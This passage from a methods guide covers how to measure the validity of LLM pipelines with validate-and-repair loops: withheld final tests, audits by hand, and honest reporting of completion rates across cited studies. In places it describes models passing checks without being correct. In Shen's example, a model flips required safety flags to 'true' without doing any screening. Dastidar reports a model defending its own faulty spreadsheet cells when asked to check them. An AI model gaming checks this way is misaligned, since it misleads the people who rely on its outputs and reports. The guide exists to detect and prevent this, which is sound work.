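In this sample, the false acceptance rate is 3 out of 7 (43%) and the false rejection rate is 8 out of 17 (47%). The factor 1 − ρ0 − ρ1 is about 0.10, so the critic barely separated good files from bad ones. The sample is too small to estimate these rates precisely, and the researchers chose it to cover different kinds of cases, so the rates in normal use may differ. *Text2World* (2025) reports a similar weakness in a related task, where a model checking PDDL files for semantic errors was right 55% of the time, only slightly better than guessing.

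GPT-4.1 mini was already an old, small model when the study appeared, but Rosa and colleagues found the same general pattern with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The stopping test often accepted these models' files, while agreement with the reference varied much more, especially on problems with time or numeric quantities.

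## Building a final check that repair has not seen

A withheld test can find errors that the stopping test misses, but only if nothing about it reaches the repair loop. A developer can build and run one in four steps:

1. Write the test from the requirement, not from the loop's error messages.
2. Keep the test and its results where the generator and repairer can't read them.
3. Freeze the finished outputs and run the test on them once, in a clean environment.
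4. Record the failures without sending any of them back for repair.

### Starting from the requirement

The loop's error messages cover only faults that the validator can already detect. If the wholesaler built a final test from them, the test would repeat the checks on fields, types and dates, and the York record would pass again. Every field must agree with the email, so a clerk should read each sampled email and write down the customer, product, quantity and dates before seeing the pipeline's record.

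The final test also needs its own code for deciding whether an output is right. Liu (2026), in *Beyond Object Validation*, describes a research package that passed every automated check although its parts contradicted each other. The ledger of findings supported a score of 60 points and a failed certificate, but the report gave 100 points. The generator and the validator shared helper functions, so the same error could affect both. The tests checked individual functions without opening the finished package.

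Liu proposes a validator that recalculates the score from the ledger with separate code. The two programs may share a general-purpose parser, but not the code that computes the decision. In the order pipeline, a shared function that read 05/10/2026 as 10 May would put the same error in the record and the answer key. Liu's evidence comes from three systems built within one research programme, and no experiment has yet compared the method with ordinary checks.

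Freezing the outputs ensures the developer tests what the customer receives. Under Liu's rules, any change after freezing cancels the earlier approvals, and the package must be rebuilt and rechecked. The wholesaler should run its export step first, then freeze the exported file and record its hash, a short code computed from the contents. If the warehouse's copy has the same hash, it is the file the clerk tested.

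### NorthCUA's protected acceptance run

The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), from the company Shanghai Qiji Zhifeng, proposes a final test of this kind for repairs to websites. NorthCUA is a family of models that operate software through its screens. In the repair loop, a coding agent edits a site, and a second agent tries it in a browser and reports any faults. In one example, the tester changes a record's title, saves it and reloads the page, but the old title returns. The tester reports this, and the coding agent tries again.

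These browser reports guide repair, so they belong to the stopping test. The proposed final acceptance run is separate and has four conditions:

- The evaluators first restore the browser's storage, the account and server data, and any outside test data.
- The repair agents can't change the checks.
- The repair agents don't receive the verdict for further revision.
- Every assigned issue stays in the denominator, even if the repair failed or the tester didn't finish.

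The clean start matters because data left over from the repair session could let a faulty patch pass the check. For example, the page might load the new title from the browser's storage even though the server never saved it.

The protocol also distinguishes a faulty output from a test that was not carried out properly. If the tester never managed to press Save, the old title is not evidence against the patch. The evaluators may rerun such attempts, but the same rerun limit applies throughout the comparison. Without a limit, a developer could keep rerunning the failures until some passed.

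The team has not reported any results from this protocol. Its worked example, a car maker's homepage, shows only the repair loop. The first browser test used a five-item checklist and exposed two defects. After the repair, the tester checked three selected items, and all passed. Checking selected items is a reasonable way to guide repair, but a final test would have to repeat all five because the repair could have broken something that worked before.

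The team also tests its automatic checkers on outcomes with known verdicts, as the wholesaler can test its validator on pairs of good and bad records. Some of the team's test cases are correct results in a different permitted form. These expose checkers that reject valid results, such as a final test that fails an order because the customer's name includes "Ltd".

### When failures return to the loop

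If the developer sends a withheld test's failures to the repairer, the test becomes part of the stopping test, so outputs must pass it to be accepted. Hiding the test's text is not enough, because a verdict alone can guide repair, as in the SWE-bench experiment by Ahmed and colleagues.

Information can also leak through the developer. Suppose the clerk finds many wrong products in orders whose emails mention two product codes, and the developer adds an instruction about this to the prompt. This is sensible, but it makes those emails a reused holdout. The developer should move them to the tuning examples and draw a new random sample from later orders.

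A team with a limited number of tests can divide them at random into several sets and open one set per release. Random division keeps the sets about equally difficult. Once failures from one set have led to a change, that set joins the stopping test and the next set becomes the final check. If the team has to write a new set, it should run the old and new sets on the same frozen version before changing the pipeline. Otherwise it can't tell whether a later change in the pass rate comes from the pipeline or from the new tests.

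Correcting a faulty test is different from repairing an output. If the clerk's answer key contains a mistake, the developer should correct the key, rescore every frozen record and disclose the change. Rescoring only the failures would bias the result upwards.

### How the choice of inputs affects a test

A withheld test can miss the same errors as the stopping test. In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this depends on the inputs, using 73 small tasks that move a program to a newer version of Python, Node.js or SQLite. In 66 of the tasks, a documented change in the new version affected the program.

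Some of these changes cause an error message, but others do not, which makes a wrong repair easy to miss. For example, the `sum()` function in newer versions of Python returns a more accurate total, which may no longer match the totals in a stored ledger.

Each repair chose from a menu of code fragments, which usually allowed about five possible programs per task. The researchers could therefore run every possible repair and count exactly how many wrong ones a check would release. They judged each repair on hidden inputs, where it had to meet the requirement and reproduce the old program's behavior on the old version.

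The release check always applied the same conditions, and only its inputs varied. A typical input represented ordinary use. An *edge input* exercised the documented change, and the researchers wrote it from the release note. The table shows averages over 52 test tasks:

| Inputs used in the check | Wrong repairs released | Correct repairs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Typical inputs only | 41.0% | 1.0% |
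| Plus one edge input from the researchers | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| Plus one input from a blind test writer | 13.0% | 1.0% |
| Plus up to three inputs from the blind writer | 7.0% | 1.0% |

One well-chosen edge input removed most of the false acceptances without blocking any additional correct repairs. With typical inputs alone, the unrepaired program passed in 18 of the 52 tasks, so the check could not show that a repair was necessary for those tasks. For 15 changes that the researchers had added since an earlier study, the edge input also cut the share of false acceptances, from 47.1% to 6.1%.

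The same people wrote the edge inputs and the hidden inputs from the same release notes, which may have made the edge inputs unusually effective. The blind test writer, a low-cost OpenAI model called GPT-5.6-luna, partly addresses this concern. It saw the requirement, the release note, a typical input with its old output, and the output checks, but not the program, the menu or the hidden inputs. Three of its inputs happened to match hidden ones, and excluding those three raised the share of wrong repairs released from 7.0% to 9.0%.

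The writer supplied only inputs. The expected outputs came from running the old program on the old version, so a mistaken prediction by the model could not be treated as the correct output. Chen and colleagues also asked the writer to flag inputs for which the old output no longer applied. When they removed the flagged inputs, the check released 15.7% of wrong repairs. The writer had tended to flag the inputs that revealed the change, and removing them prevented no false rejections.

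The percentages depend on the set of wrong repairs tested. With a much larger set, a check using typical inputs released 27.8% of wrong repairs instead of 41.0%, because most of the added errors were easy to detect. The researchers then added programs that matched the old output on typical inputs but might fail elsewhere. Of 297 such programs that were wrong, 31 passed the edge input and 24 passed the blind writer's inputs, but only 10 passed both. Some of the remaining errors were limits set slightly too high or too low, which a test can catch by using values just above and below the documented limit.

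Unlike a program, an order record has no inputs to vary. The wholesaler can instead get better evidence by comparing the record with the email. It could also test the pipeline on difficult emails, such as those that mention two lamps. These tests would reveal weaknesses, but measuring how often the pipeline fails in normal use requires a random sample of ordinary orders.

### Harder results with free-form programs

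Menus make repair easier to study but less realistic. In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues had three models write whole programs, with four attempts at each of the 52 tasks. The models never saw the edge input, so here it served as a withheld test. The table covers wrong programs that ran without an error on the typical inputs, and its percentages are averages over the documented changes:

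| | gpt-oss-20b | qwen3.6-35b | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong programs | 43 | 65 | 23 |
| Passed typical inputs | 51.7% | 65.3% | 71.3% |
| Also passed the edge input | 11.4% | 11.3% | 48.1% |
| Passed typical inputs and the model's own tests | 9 | 10 | 15 |
| Of these, rejected by the edge input | 8 | 5 | 4 |

The edge input worked well for the first two models, although the share of wrong programs that passed was slightly above the 10% maximum the researchers had predicted. It was much less effective for GPT-5.6-luna, which wrote fewer wrong programs, but nearly half of them passed. That figure is imprecise because it is based on 23 programs and nine documented changes, but it fits Iyengar's finding that a stronger model's mistakes can be harder to detect.

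No correct program failed the edge input. The models' own tests were less reliable because the models had predicted the expected outputs. These tests rejected 65% of the correct programs from gpt-oss-20b, 49% from qwen3.6 and 13% from GPT-5.6-luna.

After the experiment, the team found that programs stuck in endless loops had kept running in the background and could have slowed later tests. It fixed the fault and reran all 8,438 executions, not only the failures, and no verdict changed.

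### Who should write the test

To find out whether a model's tests share the misunderstandings in its repairs, Chen and colleagues applied each model's test inputs to the wrong repairs that every model had chosen from the menu. The table covers the 21 tasks for which every model had written usable inputs, and shows the percentage of wrong repairs that passed:

| Author of the test inputs | Repairs by GPT-5.6-luna | Repairs by Qwen3-8B | Repairs by gpt-oss-20b | Repairs by qwen3.6-35b |
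|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna, blind-writer run | 0.0 | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6-luna, second run | 0.0 | 15.7 | 12.5 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.0 | 14.3 | 17.9 | 10.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20.0 | 25.7 | 26.8 | 2.1 |
| qwen3.6-35b | 40.0 | 15.7 | 21.4 | 23.4 |

Excluding the blind-writer run, an average of 16.1% of wrong repairs passed when one model wrote both the tests and the repair, compared with 18.7% when different models wrote them. The strongest model's blind-writer run gave the best or joint-best result for every repairer. The researchers conclude that the test writer's capability seemed to matter more than its independence.

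The individual results are less clear. For both gpt-oss-20b and qwen3.6, the model's own tests were the worst at catching its mistakes, as a shared misunderstanding would produce. The two runs of GPT-5.6-luna also differed widely on Qwen3-8B's repairs. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the main results and treat the conclusion as a hypothesis. In a later test, two weaker models failed as blind writers because one model's inputs let through too many wrong repairs and the other's blocked too many correct ones. A developer has good reason to choose a strong test writer, and using one that did not make the repairs is an easy precaution.

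A spreadsheet study by Dastidar gives more weight to independence. It is a company's preliminary study of its own product, Leni, an AI business analyst. In Leni's repair loop, Claude Opus 4.6 edits a workbook and another program recalculates the formulas. A small model trained to check spreadsheets then compares the results with the request. If the small model flags an error, Opus tries to correct it.

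The loop ran on 397 benchmark tasks, and 40 of the workbooks contained errors. The small verifier flagged 8 of them, a catch rate of 20%, and Opus corrected 6 of the 8, a fix rate of 75%. The verifier raised no false alarms on the 357 correct workbooks. If the company had used this verifier as its final test before repair, it would have reported 98.0% of the workbooks as valid, when the true figure was 89.9%.

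When Dastidar moved the checking back to Opus, the model that had produced the workbooks, the number of rescued tasks fell from 6 to 2. Dastidar attributes this to Opus's tendency to defend cells it had just written instead of flagging them. But each setup was run only once, and a difference of four tasks could be due to chance. The small verifier also had special training, partly on explanations written by Opus, so it was not fully independent. The study did not test a general-purpose model that had not produced the workbooks, which would be needed to separate the effect of independence from that of specialisation.

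The two studies are compatible, since a small model trained for spreadsheet checking may be more capable at that job than a much larger general model. Neither study shows that using a different model is enough by itself.

### Tools that detect overfitted patches

For software, a developer might hope to replace the second test with a tool that recognises overfitted patches. Williams and colleagues, who found that random selection usually did at least as well as such tools, also measured their error rates. They used patches for real Java bugs, from ten older repair tools and from RepairLLaMA, which is based on a language model. The table shows the two detectors with the clearest strengths:

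| Source of patches | Detector | Wrong patches accepted (ρ0) | Correct patches rejected (ρ1) | Wrong share of accepted patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten older tools | Invalidator | 65% | 8% | 79% |
| Ten older tools | LLM4PatchCorrect | 13% | 55% | 60% |
| RepairLLaMA | Invalidator | 88% | 11% | 62% |
| RepairLLaMA | LLM4PatchCorrect | 23% | 63% | 51% |

Invalidator runs extra tests and keeps most correct patches, but it also accepts most wrong ones. LLM4PatchCorrect, which uses a language model to classify patches, rejects most wrong patches but also more than half of the correct ones. At least half of the patches it accepted were still wrong.

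No detector did significantly better than chance on RepairLLaMA's patches, using a measure that counts success on both correct and wrong patches. A third tool crashed on 425 of the 819 patches from the older repair tools, so Williams and colleagues left it out of the accuracy comparison.

Part of the difficulty is that these detectors often have no new information about what the program should do. Williams and colleagues excluded tools that need the developers' own fix, because a developer with a new bug would not have one. RepairLLaMA is much older than the coding models of late 2026, so the exact rates may not apply to those models. A detector can help a developer decide which patches to read first, but its acceptance rate is not a good estimate of how many patches are valid.

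### Auditing the order records by hand

Some requirements, such as the right lamp in the York order, have no reliable automatic test, so a person has to check them. In the example with easy and hard orders, the validator accepted 866 of 1,000 requests after three repair rounds. Once the records are frozen, a program picks 200 of the 866 at random, and the clerk checks each one against its email.

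Suppose the clerk finds 57 wrong records:

57 / 200 = 28.5%

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 23% to 35%. Applied to all 866 accepted records, this gives:

| | Wrong share | Wrong records | Valid records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of the interval | 23% | 199 | 667 |
| Best estimate | 28.5% | 247 | 619 |
| High end of the interval | 35% | 303 | 563 |

So roughly 560 to 670 of the 1,000 requests ended with a valid record, although the validator accepted 866. This range counts the 134 requests that ran out of repair attempts as failures. It is slightly wider than necessary because the clerk checked almost a quarter of the accepted records, and the usual formula is meant for samples that are a much smaller fraction of the total.

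The sample has to be random. Checking only suspicious records would make the estimate too high, and skipping confusing emails would probably make it too low. The wholesaler should also decide in advance how to score ambiguous orders, such as "the same lamps as last time" from a customer with several earlier orders. A second clerk can independently recheck part of the sample to show how often the first makes mistakes.

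A random sample of 200 contains only about 12 records from round 3, too few to measure how reliable late repairs are. The clerk could instead check 50 records from each round and weight each result by the number of records accepted in that round. The margin of error for the overall rate would grow from about 6 percentage points to 8, but the wholesaler would get an estimate for every round.

The clerk should correct the 57 wrong orders before the warehouse ships them, but they still count as failures in the validity rate. About 190 of the 666 unchecked records are also wrong. Checking all 666 at two minutes each would take about 22 hours, or seven minutes for each error found. If a wrong delivery costs the wholesaler more than seven minutes of a clerk's wages, it should check them all.

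A model could do the reading more cheaply, but the wholesaler would first have to compare its verdicts with the clerk's and correct for its error rates. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.6-luna to audit the hidden rules that defined a correct repair. In a sample of 40 tasks, the model flagged the rules in 11 as stricter than the requirement. Three people, including the study's first author, reviewed the same 40 tasks without seeing the model's verdicts, and none of them agreed with it on any of the 11.

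## Reporting the validity rate of a pipeline with repair

The wholesaler can report five different rates for the same 1,000 orders. The validator accepted 60% of first candidates, 86.6% of requests after repair, and 100% of the records the pipeline delivered as accepted. Based on the clerk's audit, about 71.5% of accepted records were valid, and about 62% of requests produced a valid record. Each rate is correct, so a developer who publishes one needs to state what it is a percentage of, which test produced it and how many repairs preceded that test.

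### One study, four pass rates

Verma's study of nine OpenAI and Anthropic models shows how far such rates can differ. In each run, the model identified the entities in a question, gathered facts about them and wrote an answer. Each of these three steps had its own schema in Pydantic, a Python library that checks data against declared fields, types and limits. If an output failed the check, the program returned the error and the model tried again, up to three times. A run ended early if a step used up its retries.

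| What the rate counts | Passed | Total | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempts at a step | 2,192 | 2,896 | 75.7% |
| All attempts, including retries | 2,871 | 3,997 | 71.8% |
| Steps, after up to three retries | 2,871 | 2,896 | 99.1% |
| Runs that completed all three steps | 948 | 973 | 97.4% |

The second row means that 28.2% of all attempts failed. Its rate is lower than the first row's because the pipeline retries only steps that failed, and 62% of the 1,101 retries passed. The rate for runs is lower than the rate for steps because one step that uses up its retries ends the run.

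The validity rate over first attempts measures how well the model follows the schema without feedback. The rate over all attempts helps a developer estimate the number of model calls, and the rate over runs shows how often a user gets a complete result.

None of the four rates measures how many answers were right, because Verma checked only whether outputs fitted the schema. Singh and colleagues found that nearly all of GPT-5.4's outputs fitted the schema, while fewer than half fully matched the reference answer.

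### How one model dominates the pooled rate

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, accounts for 17% of Verma's runs, 33% of the attempts and 78% of the failures. Verma ran it on some questions several times, and each failure led to another attempt, which gave the model still more weight in the total. Leaving it out changes the results considerably:

| | All nine models | Without Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
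| First attempts that passed | 75.7% | 90.5% |
| All attempts that failed | 28.2% | 9.3% |
| Runs completed | 97.4% | 99.9% |

Under the main schema, the share of failed attempts ranged from 3.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 66.1% for Haiku, and the unweighted average across the nine models was 16.7%. A pooled rate therefore depends heavily on how often the researcher ran each model. Verma reports the models separately for this reason, and a developer whose pipeline uses several models should do the same.

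### From 475 failures to 24

Haiku attempted 475 steps, and all 475 first attempts failed because the model had put its JSON inside a markdown fence, although the prompt told it not to. The last two rows of this table follow from Verma's totals:

| Attempt | Steps attempted | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 475 | 0 | 475 |
| First retry | 475 | 240 | 235 |
| Second retry | 235 | 91 | 144 |
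| Third retry | 144 | 120 | 24 |

Of the 475 steps, 451 eventually passed. The other 24 exhausted their allowed attempts and each ended a run, so Haiku completed 142 of 166 runs (85.5%). It needed 9.4 attempts per completed run, counting attempts in failed runs, compared with about 3.1 for the GPT-5.6 models.

The last retry had the highest pass rate, at 83%, although repair usually becomes less productive with each round. The error messages are a likely reason, because a parsing error does not show schema faults inside the code fence. On the first retry, 165 outputs were still fenced and received a second parsing error. After that, no outputs were fenced and every failure was a text that exceeded its length limit, so the model could see from the error message which limit it had broken.

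All 24 steps that ran out of retries broke the same length limit on every attempt. In 23 of them, the model received only one message about the limit. With a budget of two retries, 144 steps would have run out instead of 24, so the completion rate depends on the budget and the messages as well as the model.

Verma removed the fences from 681 failed outputs across all the models and checked the contents again. Only 327 (48.0%) passed. The other 354 had another fault, usually excessive length, that was not included in the parsing error sent to the model. Verma suggests removing the fence before writing the error message but did not test whether this would reduce the number of retries.

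Removing fences before validation would also have raised the reported first-attempt validity rate from 75.7% to 85.8% for the same outputs. A report therefore has to say what the program does to an output before checking it.

Hidden faults can also mislead a developer who compares prompts. When Verma added examples of correct and incorrect formatting to Haiku's prompt, 25.0% of attempts were fenced, compared with 49.0% under the original prompt. Length failures seemed to rise from 14.4% to 22.7%. But when Verma also counted the length faults hidden inside fences, the rate was 37.8% with the original prompt and 36.9% with the examples. The new prompt had probably exposed faults that were already common. The runs were not matched by question, so they do not show which prompt is better.

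### Length limits slightly below normal output

A small change to the schema can move the validity rate as much as several rounds of repair. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 28 of 178 attempts under Verma's main schema, 18 of them because a text was too long. Most of the overruns were small:

| Field | Limit (characters) | Texts over the limit | Their length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on coverage | 250 | 8 | 251–315 |
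| Answer | 400 | 9 | 417–500 |
| Fact | 400 | 1 | 480 |

Verma then checked the same 178 stored outputs against a schema with limits of 1,000, 1,200 and 800 characters. Eighteen outputs that had previously failed now passed, which lowered the failure rate from 15.7% to 5.6% without any change to the text.

The stricter limits may have been necessary, for instance if a database column holds only 250 characters. If they were arbitrary, the pipeline was making repairs that no user needed. Before setting a limit, the developer should measure the length of normal outputs and check how much the receiving program can store. The report should state the limits, because validity rates for the same model are not comparable if they come from different schemas.

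### A reporting table for the order records

The wholesaler can put everything a reader needs into one table. The costs assume 2 cents for each generation or repair, including its check. The pipeline made 1,000 generations and 848 repairs, which cost $36.96.

| Item | Result for the order records |
|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000 emails, none excluded |
| Stopping test | Required fields, data types and the date rule |
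| Acceptance threshold | No errors; fixed before the run and the same in every round |
| Repair budget | Three repairs after the first generation |
| First-pass validity | 600 of 1,000 (60.0%) |
| Newly accepted in round 1 | 138 |
| Newly accepted in round 2 | 76 |
| Newly accepted in round 3 | 52 |
| Accepted in total | 866 of 1,000 (86.6%) |
| Exhausted cases | 134 of 1,000 (13.4%), sent to a clerk |
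| Final test | Different from the stopping test: a clerk compares every field with the email |
| Audit sample | 200 accepted records, chosen at random after the outputs were frozen; no results returned to the loop |
| Audited validity of accepted records | 143 of 200 (71.5%; 95% interval 65% to 77%) |
| Estimated validity over all requests | 62% (56% to 67%) |
| Model cost per accepted record | 4.3 cents |
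| Model cost per valid record | 6.0 cents (5.5 to 6.6) |

The cost per valid record leaves out the clerk's work. If the clerk enters the 134 exhausted orders correctly at 40 cents each, the total rises to $90.56 for about 753 valid orders, or 12 cents each. This total excludes the cost of wrong deliveries and the cost of the audit, which belongs on a separate line because the wholesaler pays it only when it measures the pipeline.

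Kiecker and colleagues call for papers to report and justify their repair budgets, and the table should also show how the developer counts rounds. *A Multi-Agent Pipeline for Source-Grounded Synthetic Note Generation from Longitudinal Structured EHR* (2026) describes a system that writes artificial medical notes. Its "Round 1" is the first generation, so its three rounds amount to a budget of two repairs. The system accepted 1,031 of 1,485 notes in the first round, 266 in the second and 60 in the third, and discarded the other 128.

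In a pipeline with several checks, each check's pass rate needs its own denominator. For example, Wang and colleagues generated 1,152 additional tasks for their simulated phone apps. The recordings supported 985 of these, 853 passed validation within three waves of repair, and 768 entered training. The validation rate is 86.6% if the denominator is the supported tasks and 74.0% if it is all generated tasks. Wang and colleagues report every count, so readers can calculate either rate.

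Excluded cases also need their own line in the report. In the RubricCraft study, Hasanbeig and colleagues accepted 99% of 305 rubrics within two repairs. They left out 16 of the run's 321 tasks because of infrastructure problems. Including those 16 in the denominator lowers the rate to 94%. Leaving out a case is reasonable if the fault lay outside the system, but the reader should be able to see how much the exclusions change the rate.

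The wholesaler should also keep a file with one line per order, recording the result of every round and of the audit. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) recommends keeping this sequence of results for each candidate because it shows what each test contributed.

### Comparing two systems

In a fair comparison, both systems get the same requests, repair budget and final test, and the denominator of each validity rate includes every request.

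Unequal budgets alone can produce a large difference in success rates. *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (2026) reports results for one system on 110 engineering simulations, with several different limits on calls to the simulation software. The system succeeded on 71.8% of cases with at most two calls and on 96.4% with at most ten. If the limits were not reported, a reader might think these results came from two systems of very different quality. With one call, the system succeeded on 0.9% of cases, but that figure is not first-pass validity, because a typical case needs one call to build a mesh and another to run the solver.

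The number of repairs is also a poor measure of the budget if one system's repairs cost far more than the other's. In that case, the developer can give both systems the same spending limit per request, or compare the cost per valid output.

Using the same final test for two systems means running it outside both. Chaves and colleagues did this for their two builders. They counted missing or untested pipelines as failures, because averaging over only the tested pipelines favours whichever builder stops earlier.

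*Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (Shapiro, Al-Khatib et al., 2026) uses a similar protocol to compare six ways of calling the same OpenAI model from Python on five business tasks. It reports validity after the first call and again after a maximum number of calls that is the same for every system. It repeats the schema check itself instead of relying on each system's own report, and it keeps failed calls in the denominator. A separate score measures whether the content is correct. On the extraction task, this score flagged 642 of 1,194 schema-valid outputs (54%) as possible errors, which people had yet to confirm.

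When failures are kept in the denominator, it is important to record their causes. In the main run by Shapiro and colleagues, only 38.8% of the outputs from the plain version, which used no framework, fitted the schema. In a smaller follow-up test, all of its outputs did. Each case in the main run had three repeats, and on three of the five tasks the plain version's pass rate was exactly one third. Technical failures in two of the three repeats would produce that pattern. The plain version's valid outputs also scored about as well as those of the better frameworks. The 38.8% figure is therefore weak evidence about the plain version's quality, though it was right to count the failures.

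When each task is run several times, the validity rate can be reported per run or per task. *CAPRI* (2026) tests a system that repairs proofs for the proof assistant Isabelle, with three runs for each task. A single attempt produced a valid repair in 22 of 36 runs, and a loop with error messages did so in 31. The number of tasks repaired at least once rose only from 10 to 11 of 12. The loop mainly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already repair.

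A single rate may still not settle which system is better. Suppose a supplier offers the wholesaler a pipeline with "98% validity". It declines 300 of the 1,000 emails as unclear and its validator accepts 686 of the other 700 records. The clerk audits both systems in the same way and finds that 90% of the supplier's accepted records are correct:

| Per 1,000 requests | Wholesaler's pipeline | Supplier's pipeline |
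|---|---|---|
| Accepted records | 866 | 686 |
| Valid share of accepted records | 71.5% | 90% |
| Valid records | 619 | 617 |
| Wrong records accepted | 247 | 69 |
| Orders left for the clerk | 134 | 314 |

The two systems produce almost the same number of valid records, but the supplier's makes far fewer errors. It prevents 178 wrong deliveries but leaves 180 more orders for the clerk, which costs $72 at 40 cents each. If the model costs are similar, the supplier's pipeline is the better choice unless a wrong delivery costs less than about 40 cents.

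*Large Language Models for Structured Clinical Data Analysis* (2026) defines three quantities that capture this difference. Coverage (C) is the share of requests that get an output, and accuracy (A) is the share of those outputs that are correct. The risk of an incorrect output per request is then

R = C × (1 − A).

For the wholesaler's pipeline, R is 0.866 × 0.285 = 24.7%. For the supplier's, it is 0.686 × 0.10 = 6.9%.

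### How to recognise a completion rate

A completion rate is the share of requests for which the loop produced an accepted output within its repair limit. Papers often report it as validity, compliance or success. A published rate is a completion rate if the test used to calculate it is the same test that ends repair.

In *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability*, Shen (2026) reports how many outputs passed a schema check before repair and after each repair round. Three small open-weight models each wrote structured clinical records for 320 invented patient cases, which gave 960 outputs. The check accepted 854 of them (89.0%) at first, 77 more after one repair and 19 more after two. The third repair added none, so the final rate was 950 of 960, or 99.0%. Shen also states that passing the schema does not imply clinical correctness.

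Many papers describe their tests less clearly. Several other signs can help:

- Nobody compared the outputs with the source or with independent answers. Shen's validator checks that a diagnosis code has the right format, but would accept a code that does not exist.
- The repairer can pass by writing a required value. Shen's schema requires two safety flags, for allergy checks and drug-interaction screening, to be "true". A model that writes "false" receives an error and can correct it by changing the word, without any screening.
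- No output could get worse by the paper's measure. Shen counts 96 outputs that went from failing to passing and none that went the other way. A loop that leaves accepted outputs alone can hardly produce any other result, so the zero is not evidence that repair is harmless.
- The rate covers only outputs that the pipeline returned, or the numbers of exhausted and excluded cases are missing.
- The rate rises with each round, and the paper gives no independent measure of quality beside it.

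A completion rate is still useful, because it shows how often the next program will receive something it can read. The developer only has to describe it accurately, with the test, the count, the denominator and the budget in the same sentence:

| Case | Accurate wording |
|---|---|
| Verma's runs | "948 of 973 runs (97.4%) produced output that fitted the schema at all three steps, with up to three retries per step. We did not check whether the content was correct." |
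| Shen's clinical records | "After up to three repairs, 950 of 960 outputs (99.0%) passed the schema check that also ended repair. We did not assess clinical correctness." |
| The order records, without an audit | "Our validator accepted 866 of 1,000 orders (86.6%) within three repairs, including 600 without repair. The same validator decided when repair stopped, so this is a completion rate." |
| The order records, with an audit | "Our validator accepted 866 of 1,000 orders within three repairs. A clerk compared a random sample of 200 accepted records with the emails and found 143 correct (71.5%, 95% interval 65% to 77%)." |
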